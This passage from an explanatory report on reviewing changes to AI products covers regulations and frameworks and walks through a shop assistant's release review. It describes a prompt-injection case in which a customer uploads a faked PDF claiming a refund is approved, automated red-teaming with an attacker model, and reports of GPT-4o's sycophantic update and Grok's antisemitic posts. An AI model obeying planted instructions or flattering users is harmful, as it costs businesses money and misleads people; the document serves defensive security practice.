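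On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, and readers will need that name to find the drafts. The change followed an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The January draft was still the newest item on the project's page at that point, so NIST's advice on analysing a prompt edit may be some time away.

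OWASP, a community that publishes free guidance on software security, already has more specific rules in its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard*. Version 1.0 is voluntary and has testable requirements at three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system. Level 2 is for most live products, including those that customers use, and Level 3 is for systems such as critical infrastructure.

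The chapter on changes is *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*. In its April 2026 text, prompt templates and agents' policies and tool definitions "require approved review before deployment". This Level 1 requirement sets no minimum size of change, so it covers a one-line edit. Models must also pass safety evaluations with defined thresholds before they go live.

At Level 2, a team has to repeat its safety tests after compressing a model to make it cheaper to run. A team could easily mistake compression for a change that affects only cost. At Level 3, a failed test blocks deployment automatically. Only people named in advance can override the block, and they have to document a business reason.

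### When the supplier makes the change

These rules help only if the company knows that its system has changed. A supplier can alter the filters, routing or hidden instructions behind a hosted model without changing the model's name.

For this reason, the OWASP chapter requires companies to list the hosted models they depend on, including any fallback model. For a product built on Claude Fable 5.1, the list would show that some requests go to Opus 4.8, which was easier to attack in Anthropic's browser tests. At Level 2, the company must also log the exact model identifier the supplier returns, or record that the supplier didn't give one.

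Any change the supplier makes to the model, its version or the routing must "trigger security re-evaluation before continued use in high-risk workflows". If the furniture shop counts refunds as high-risk and its supplier changes the model overnight, the shop would have to switch off the refund tool in the morning until it had finished testing.

The UK Code and the ETSI standard offer a way to avoid this. They recommend that developers give customers early access to a new model and let them request a specific version, so that customers can stay on the old version while they test the new one. Since this is only a recommendation, the shop should have both written into its contract.

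### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes much heavier duties when a system changes, but only for some products. Its "high-risk" systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The company responsible for such a system, which the Act calls the provider, must carry out a conformity assessment before release to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on cybersecurity. It must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". These duties haven't taken effect yet.

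A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. This doesn't depend on how much text or code changed, so one new line in a prompt could qualify if it badly weakened the system's resistance to attack. An update that the provider had planned for might not qualify, even if it is large.

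The definition of a substantial change is awkward to apply to AI products. The provider may have to test a change to find out whether it affects compliance, and that testing is much of the work of a new assessment. A provider that doesn't test can more easily convince itself that the change wasn't substantial. The definition works best when the provider already tests every change for its own reasons.

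The furniture shop's assistant isn't high-risk while it only answers questions about sofas. But if the shop let it decide which customers can pay in instalments, the assistant would be assessing their credit. The shop would then need a conformity assessment for the first time and could become the system's provider. ETSI also warns that operators can become providers under the Act if they change a system. A proposal for a new feature should therefore state whether the feature gives the product a new purpose, as well as what it lets the model read and do.

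### Reports on the most powerful models

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to companies that develop models using more than 10^26 computing operations. When such a company deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report by the time of release, but it doesn't need the state's approval. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks.

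SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they decide when a model has been "substantially modified" and needs a new report. The law doesn't define the term, so the criteria can change as the technology does, but two companies could make the same change and reach different conclusions.

In the EU, developers of the most powerful models can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must carry out the Code's risk assessment before releasing such a model and again "ahead of a significant update". They record the results in a model report, which they must update when their reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold.

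The Code reduces these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the company doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on such a model or use independent outside evaluators. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that companies judge similarity by comparing benchmark results and other characteristics, such as the models' architecture. They usually have enough information to do this only for their own models.

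The exemption makes sense for a minor update, since repeating every outside evaluation would cost a lot and probably reveal little, but its soundness depends on which benchmarks the company compares. In Franco's jailbreak study, one-shot persuasion worked far more often on Claude Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, and comparing the two models' scores in maths, coding and biology wouldn't reveal that. A company that wants to claim similar safety should have to test both versions with fresh attacks.

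### How OpenAI decides whether to update a report

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. The company still bases its handling of the most serious risks on its older Preparedness Framework. The new framework has a much lower threshold for harm and includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

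For each model, OpenAI documents why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could make that reasoning fail. These conditions resemble the list of assumptions in a safety case. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that the reasoning has been "materially undermined", it assesses the risks again and updates the report.

OpenAI gives three examples of what could trigger a new assessment: further training that might materially change what the model can do, new uses or connections to OpenAI's own systems that might materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. Under the second example, a feature that connects an unchanged model to a new system can be enough.

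OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, even if nothing has triggered an update. It considers an update unnecessary if any one of these is true:

- The model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU Code.

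The first exception is too broad for a security review. A model's capabilities can stay the same while attackers get better, as Gray Swan showed when it trained a stronger attacker against an unchanged Fable 5.1. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a narrower exception, which also requires that the model's tendencies and the tools it can use haven't changed. Under the second exception, customers may keep using the older model long after its successor comes out, with no new report on the older model.

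Between full assessments, OpenAI may run "light touch evaluations", for instance when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have materially changed. The results help it decide whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. This is a sensible way to handle frequent updates, since a quick test can show which ones need a full assessment. But OpenAI writes in its framework only that it "may from time to time" run these evaluations, which doesn't commit it to running one for every update.

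An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic could prompt a light-touch evaluation, but that evaluation might not detect the problem. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Sycophancy is closest to manipulation, but OpenAI's examples of manipulation are influence operations and election interference, and OpenAI says its approach to that risk is still exploratory.

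California also requires OpenAI to explain in the framework how it recognises a "substantially modified" model. The framework contains no separate test for this. Its triggers for updating a report apply to models subject to the EU's AI Act, and it is unclear whether OpenAI uses the same triggers in California.

### New features on large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act can require an assessment because of a new feature, even if the model stays the same. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. These platforms must assess certain risks every year and before deploying functions "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections or children.

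In January 2026 the European Commission opened a case against X over Grok, after people had used it to make sexualised images of real people. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before deploying Grok's functions on the platform. Opening a case doesn't establish that X broke the law, but it shows that a regulator can treat adding an AI feature to an existing platform as a change that needs its own assessment.

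The Act's wording fits new features better than edits to a system prompt. An image generator is clearly a function, but an instruction for Grok to match the tone of a thread may not be, even though such an instruction contributed to the antisemitic posts of July 2025. A platform could argue that it had only adjusted a function it had already assessed. The yearly assessment would still cover the edited bot, but possibly many months after the edit.

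### Changes approved in advance

Since a change in US law in December 2022, a medical device manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with its device. For a device that uses AI, the plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what benefits and risks they could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new application.

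Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on images from new scanners, provided that the new version finds at least as many strokes in a fixed set of scans as the current one and raises no more false alarms. By approving the plan, the FDA approves future versions that meet these conditions.

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

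Advance approval suits changes whose results a company can measure with a stable test. It is harder to use for security because a fixed set of attacks goes out of date, so a plan for an AI product would also have to specify how testers develop new attacks.

The furniture shop could use the idea for small, frequent edits. It might approve updates to the week's offers in advance, provided software confirms that only the prices and product names in the complete prompt have changed. Staff wouldn't have to review 50 harmless edits a year, but an edit that added an instruction would fall outside the plan and go to a reviewer.

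### A prompt edit and a model update under each rule

Suppose the shop adds the instruction from the earlier refund example, "resolve complaints in one conversation", to its assistant's system prompt. Separately, its supplier trains one of its most capable models further and releases a new version, which the shop adopts. In the table, the shop follows the voluntary standards, using NIST's controls for moderate-impact systems and OWASP's Level 2, and the supplier has signed the EU Code.

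| Rule | Prompt edit | Model update |
|---|---|---|
| UK Code and ETSI standard | Risk analysis required if a prompt counts as configuration; log recommended | Shop has to run its own evaluations and tell users first; full new security testing recommended if the update is "major" |
| NIST CM-3 and CM-4 | Impact analysis required; approval required if the shop has put prompts on its list | The same, if model changes are on the list |
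| OWASP, change-control chapter | Approved review required | Safety evaluation required before the switch |
| EU AI Act, substantial modification | Not triggered, because the assistant isn't high-risk | Not triggered, for the same reason |
| California's SB 53 | Not triggered | Supplier has to publish a report if the model is "substantially modified" |
| EU Code for general-purpose models | Not triggered | Supplier has to update its report if its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold |
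| OpenAI's framework, if OpenAI is the supplier | Not triggered | Light touch evaluation possible; full reassessment if the change is material |
| Digital Services Act | Not triggered, because the shop is too small | Not triggered, for the same reason |
| FDA change plans | Not relevant, because the assistant isn't a medical device | Not relevant |

The shop chose to follow every rule in the table that covers the prompt edit. The laws mainly cover severe harms, sensitive uses and very large companies, so a small business can comply with all of them and still release an unreviewed edit.

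The model update triggers more rules, but those that bind the supplier won't help the shop much, because a report on catastrophic risks may not cover undeserved refunds.

CM-4 is the least specific rule in the table, and it may catch the most changes because it covers any change to the system. For example, xAI's code update brought back Grok's retired instructions without anyone having to edit a stored prompt. A rule about reviewing prompt templates might not have applied to that update, but CM-4 would have.

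## One change taken through a full review

NIST's CM-4 control requires an organisation to analyse the security effects of every change, but does not specify how. The following example, including its numbers, is invented. It follows one release of the furniture shop's assistant from proposal to approval.

The assistant that customers use today is the baseline. It reads customers' messages, product reviews and the shop's help pages. It can look up the logged-in customer's orders, refund up to £50 per order, and hand a conversation over to staff. The shop wants to make three changes in one release:

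- Customers will be able to attach photos and PDFs, mainly to show damage.
- The system prompt will gain the line "Refuse only when you have no way to help", because the assistant wrongly turns away 7 percent of honest requests.
- The model will move to the supplier's new version, which is cheaper and better at reading images.

### The pre-launch checklist

The shop completed a checklist before it first launched the assistant. It doesn't have to do so again, but if it did, the new release would pass:

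| Requirement | Does the new release meet it? |
|---|---|
| The assistant refuses a fixed set of 200 harmful requests | Yes, all 200 |
| Customers log in before the assistant opens their orders | Yes |
| The shop encrypts customers' data | Yes, including attachments |
| A classifier screens for planted instructions | Yes, it is switched on |
| Software limits refunds to £50 per order | Yes |
| A security engineer has reviewed the design and the code | Yes, and uploads go through a virus scanner |
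| The team can restore the previous version | Yes |

Every answer is true, but the classifier never receives the attachments. It screens only messages and reviews, which were the only text from outsiders when the shop wrote the checklist.

A more professional checklist might not have caught this either. Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, covers topics ranging from spare capacity to failing datacentres. Its two-line security section includes a design review, a code audit, spam risk, authentication and encrypted connections, all of which the shop could also tick.

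### What differs from the baseline

The change review starts with a written comparison of the release and the baseline, covering inputs, data, actions, exits and users.

The new inputs are photos and PDFs. A customer can upload a file that anyone could have written, such as an "assembly guide" from an online forum. But the most likely attacker is a customer who wants money and fakes a PDF damage report from the shop's own warehouse, with a note that the refund is approved.

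The files also bring in new data, which might include a neighbour's address in a photo of a delivery note. The assistant gets no new tools, but the new prompt line could lead it to issue refunds it used to refuse.

The product team's proposal lists no new ways for data to leave the business. When the reviewer follows a PDF through the system, she finds that an outside company's service converts the file into text, so customers' documents do leave. The service also opens any web address it finds in a file. The team switches that function off and adds the outside company to its list of suppliers.

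The customers who can use the assistant stay the same, but staff will now open strangers' files whenever the assistant hands over a conversation.

### Which defences to test again

The reviewer then checks every existing mitigation against every change:

| Existing mitigation | Attachments | Prompt line | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's training to ignore planted instructions | Retest: instructions may now be in files | Retest: the line may make the model more obliging | Retest: the training is different |
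| Refund rules in the system prompt | Retest: files can contain false evidence | Retest: the line may conflict with them | Retest: the model may weigh them differently |
| Classifier for planted instructions | Retest: it doesn't receive files | Retest: other attacks may now get past the model | Retest: same reason |
| Filter that removes outside links | Retest: the model may copy links from files | No | Retest: the model may write links in a form the filter misses |
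| Handover of doubtful cases to staff | Retest: staff will open the files | Retest: the assistant may hand over fewer cases | Retest: same reason |
| £50 refund limit in software | No | No | No |
| Access only to the customer's own orders | No | No | No |

Fourteen of the 21 combinations need a new test. The last two defences don't depend on what the model reads or how it behaves, so the reviewer only has to confirm that the release doesn't change their code or settings.

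The product team already knows that the classifier doesn't receive files, but isn't worried. When it added attachments to the current assistant, attacks succeeded 3.1 percent of the time, below the shop's limit of 5 percent. It also tested the prompt line and the new model separately, and both passed. OpenAI was similarly reassured about each change in its GPT-4o update.

### Removing one change at a time

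The reviewer tests the baseline, the full release, and the release with each change removed in turn. The shop freezes all other changes and experiments while the tests run. Anthropic had trouble reproducing its April 2026 bug in Claude Code partly because two unrelated experiments were running, one of which hid the bug in most sessions.

The stored attack suite contains 400 past attacks, and the testers run each one five times. An attacker model also writes a separate set of 1,000 fresh attacks against each version, using any input that version accepts. The model has ten rounds to revise each attack after a refusal, and the testers then run the final wording once. An attack succeeds if the refund tool pays out on an order that doesn't qualify. The table also includes the product team's earlier results from the same tests.

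| Version | Stored attacks | Fresh attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline plus attachments | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| Baseline plus prompt line | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Baseline plus new model | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Full release | 1.5% | **12.1%** |
| Full release without attachments | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Full release without prompt line | 0.7% | 6.3% |
| Full release without new model | 0.8% | 5.8% |

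The attack success rate stays below 5 percent with any one change alone, but reaches 12.1 percent with all three. Adding up the three separate increases would have given 4.3 percent. The effects multiply because each change weakens a different part of the defence. Attachments make attacks about five times as likely to succeed, because the classifier had been stopping four in five of them. The prompt line and the new model each roughly double the share of attacks that succeed after getting past the classifier.

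The stored attacks would have given little warning. The shop collected them from an assistant that couldn't read files, so none of them uses an attachment.

Of the three removals, only taking out attachments brings the rate below the limit. The other two results are close enough to 5 percent that the excess might be due to chance, but the shop shouldn't release a version that would pass only by chance.

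With three changes, the shop can test all eight combinations. With ten, it could instead remove them one at a time, which would take only 12 versions, including the baseline and the full release. This shortcut can miss the cause if two changes each create the same vulnerability, because the rate stays high when the team removes either one. If no single removal helps, the team has to remove changes in pairs.

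The reviewer also runs 1,000 real customer questions through both versions. The baseline wrongly refuses 70 of them and the full release wrongly refuses 30, so the product team has good reason to want the prompt line.

### The decision and its record

The shop approves the prompt line and the new model, which together have a rate of 2.4 percent, and holds back attachments. The approved version becomes the new baseline.

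Engineers then send the text from every file, including any text in photos, through the classifier. Attachments return two weeks later in a separate release. New attacks on this version succeed 3.4 percent of the time, because the classifier still misses some text in blurred or tilted photos.

That is within the limit, but the reviewer asks for one more defence. The £50 ceiling applies to each order, so if somebody posts a working PDF online, 1,000 customers could use it to take £50,000 in a weekend. The shop adds a software limit of £2,000 a day on the assistant's total refunds, about twice the normal amount. After that, staff decide, so a fraudster who uses up the daily limit makes honest customers wait.

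The shop then approves attachments for 5 percent of customers, widening access only if the results hold, and writes down the following:

- **Owner:** the head of customer service, whose budget pays for undeserved refunds.
- **Remaining risk:** at 200 attempts a month, about seven undeserved refunds, costing up to £340. A widely shared attack could cost up to £2,000 a day until staff stop it.
- **Rollback:** switch off attachments and confirm that the assistant no longer reads them. If attacks continue, switch off refunds, then restore the old prompt and the old model together.
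- **End of the approval:** after six months, or earlier if one of the events below occurs.

The approval ends early if the supplier changes the model, or if the shop changes the refund rules, the classifier or the file converter. A higher refund limit or a new file type, tool or exit also ends it, as does a real attack that the tests missed or a newly published jailbreak that works on the assistant. The shop then has two weeks to repeat the affected parts of the review. If an attack has succeeded, the shop switches off attachments in the meantime.

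Switching off one feature is easy if the shop plans for it. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter in its book on running large services, describes "feature flags" that let engineers reverse each change independently and immediately. The removal tests show which of these partial rollbacks are safe. If the shop had released all three original changes and then withdrawn only the new model, attacks would still have succeeded 5.8 percent of the time.

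An event can end an approval only if someone notices it, and changes by suppliers are easy to miss. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates Britain's financial firms, reviewed how a sample of them handled changes in 2019. Its report, *Implementing technology change*, says that most firms didn't effectively track changes made by outside companies. Such changes caused 22 percent of the third-party incidents that regulated firms reported that year. The shop therefore has software check the model's identifier every day. The software also runs a small set of stored attacks every night, in case the supplier changes something without changing the identifier.

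### What a checklist still does better

A checklist records whether the product meets fixed requirements, while a change review covers what is new since the last approved version, whether each defence still works with it, and how long the review's conclusions will remain valid. "A classifier screens for planted instructions" was a good requirement, and the shop still met it, but it became insufficient because the product had a new input.

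The shop could now add "the classifier receives every kind of input" to its checklist. Google built its checklist in much the same way, ideally justifying every question with a previous launch disaster. The list kept growing, and at one point engineers needed a vice president's approval to add a question. Someone also reviewed the whole list once or twice a year for outdated items.

A checklist can also reveal problems that a comparison with the baseline can't. If the shop has never backed up its order records, the comparison shows no difference because neither version has a backup, but a checklist item about backups exposes the problem.

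Checklists are also quick and consistent. One Google launch engineer took 350 launches through the checklist in three and a half years. According to the summary of Kirsch's (2017) talk, *Reliable Launches at Scale*, the common checklist helped make the results of reviews reproducible, and Google later turned it into a self-service tool. But using the checklist takes judgement, and a new launch engineer needed about six months of training to understand why each question was there and what the answers implied.

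Google used its checklist more than once per product. It counted any new code that made a visible change to an application as a launch, and sometimes had 70 launches a week. That is much closer to change review than the shop's single check before opening day. But a prompt edit or a supplier's model update might not count as a launch under this definition, because either can happen without new code.

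Experimental evidence also suggests that a checklist adds little once reviewers know what to look for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review a code change with two security flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an outdated method of protecting passwords.

Of 33 people who received no instructions about security, one found the first flaw and seven found the second. Some of the others said security wasn't their responsibility. Of 41 people asked to look for security problems, 19 found the first flaw and 25 found the second. Two more groups received the same request and a checklist. One group's checklist covered only points relevant to that change, but neither checklist made a significant difference.

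The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the checklist, and the participants reviewed ordinary code rather than prompts or models. A checklist might also help more on a reviewer's hundredth change of the year, when attention has faded. But asking had a large effect and takes almost no effort. The experts who tested GPT-4o's April 2025 update before its release had a similar problem, since nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.

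### Does approval make changes safer?

The strongest objection to a full review is that heavy approval slows teams down without making their changes safer. The best-known evidence comes from DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, a survey of almost 1,000 people who work in or near software development.

DORA sorted respondents' teams into four groups by how often they released changes, how long a change took to go live, how quickly they recovered from failures and how often changes failed. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group if significant changes at their organisation needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager. Those with a clear approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group. The same survey found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

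The study design can't establish that approval boards caused the poor results. DORA surveyed people at one point in time, and recruited them through email lists, social media and their colleagues. An organisation with many failures may create a board because of them, and DORA observes that organisations often respond to problems by adding approvals. Speed is also part of how DORA defines a low performer, so a slow approval process pushes a team towards the bottom group even if it prevents some failures. The result for failed changes, which matters more here, avoids that last problem.

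Later evidence mostly supports this. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* found that firms with highly traditional approvals were nine times more likely to have a very inefficient change process. However, both companies sell tools for automating software delivery, and the finding is about inefficiency rather than failure.

The FCA had better data, because it analysed more than a million actual changes. Approval boards approved more than 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none all year. Major changes still caused incidents 3.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for all changes. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases did better.

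The boards may have been useful despite these figures. Teams may fix problems before a board meets, and major changes are harder to get right. The FCA also found fewer incidents at firms whose arrangements for governing changes were more than a year old. That supports having a settled process, though not necessarily a board.

Google Cloud (2025), reporting DORA's later research, says that teams' use of AI is still associated with less stable software delivery. It attributes this to AI speeding up development, because a larger number of changes causes instability without controls such as strong automated testing.

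None of this research measures attacks. DORA counts a change as a failure only if it degrades the service and needs a remedy such as a rollback, so the shop's full release would probably have counted as a success. The assistant would have stayed online and refused fewer honest customers, and the people collecting undeserved refunds would have had no reason to complain. DORA's finding therefore doesn't show whether security reviews prevent attacks.

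The argument for small releases still applies. Suppose the shop had released its original three changes a month apart, starting with attachments, and tested each against the version then live. Attachments would have passed at 3.1 percent. The prompt line would have raised the rate to 5.8 percent, so the shop would have held that change back and known to investigate it. But this works only if the shop keeps its fixed limit. Under Cisco's 3-point rule alone, both releases would have passed, because they add 2.5 and 2.7 points.

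Slow approval can also harm security by delaying fixes. If the shop's approval board meets once a month, a known vulnerability may stay unfixed for weeks. DORA recommends making the normal process fast and reliable enough to use in an emergency.

### Three tiers of review

A full review of every change would be too slow, and DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because it leaves reviewers with less attention for the risky ones. The shop can sort its changes into three tiers:

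| Tier | Changes | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests only | Weekly prices and offers, if nothing else in the complete prompt changes; code updates that leave the prompt, permissions, safeguards and exits alone | Software compares the complete prompt and settings with the baseline, runs the stored attacks and customer questions, and releases the change if the results are within the limits |
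| Second reviewer | Prompt wording that doesn't affect refunds, refusals or the handling of outside text; new help pages by staff; a stricter classifier | The same tests, plus a colleague whose task is to work out what an attacker could newly do |
| Full review | A new model; a new input that outsiders can write; a new tool, exit or group of users; a higher refund limit; a looser classifier; a prompt line asking for fewer refusals | Every step in the worked example |

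All three of the shop's original changes belong in the top tier. Several second-tier changes in one release should also get a full review, since they might interact.

The shop has to sort changes by their effect on security, and size is a poor guide to that. Google gave low-risk launches an "almost trivial" checklist, and by 2008 these launches made up 30 percent of its reviews. One example was a feature that added no new server programs and increased traffic by less than 10 percent. Those conditions made sense for preventing outages, but a prompt edit that tells the assistant to refuse less would meet both of them despite its effect on security.

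A full review mainly takes computer time. In Mitra's Gemma tests, each set of fresh attacks took about four hours. At that speed, the five versions in the reviewer's comparison would take about 20 hours. The comparison with the baseline and the table of defences might take two people one day.

The person proposing a change has a reason to choose the lightest tier, so software should assign the tier based on what has changed in the prompt, tools, permissions and settings. Anyone should be able to move a change up a tier, but nobody on the product team should be able to move it down. Google found that engineers tend to get around a process they consider too burdensome, especially close to a deadline. An unusual number of emergency edits would suggest that this is happening at the shop.

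The sorting rules can also be wrong. Each month, the shop could pick a few changes at random from the automatic tier and give them a full review. If one turns out to have raised the attack success rate, the shop should correct the rule that let it through and recheck other changes that passed under it.
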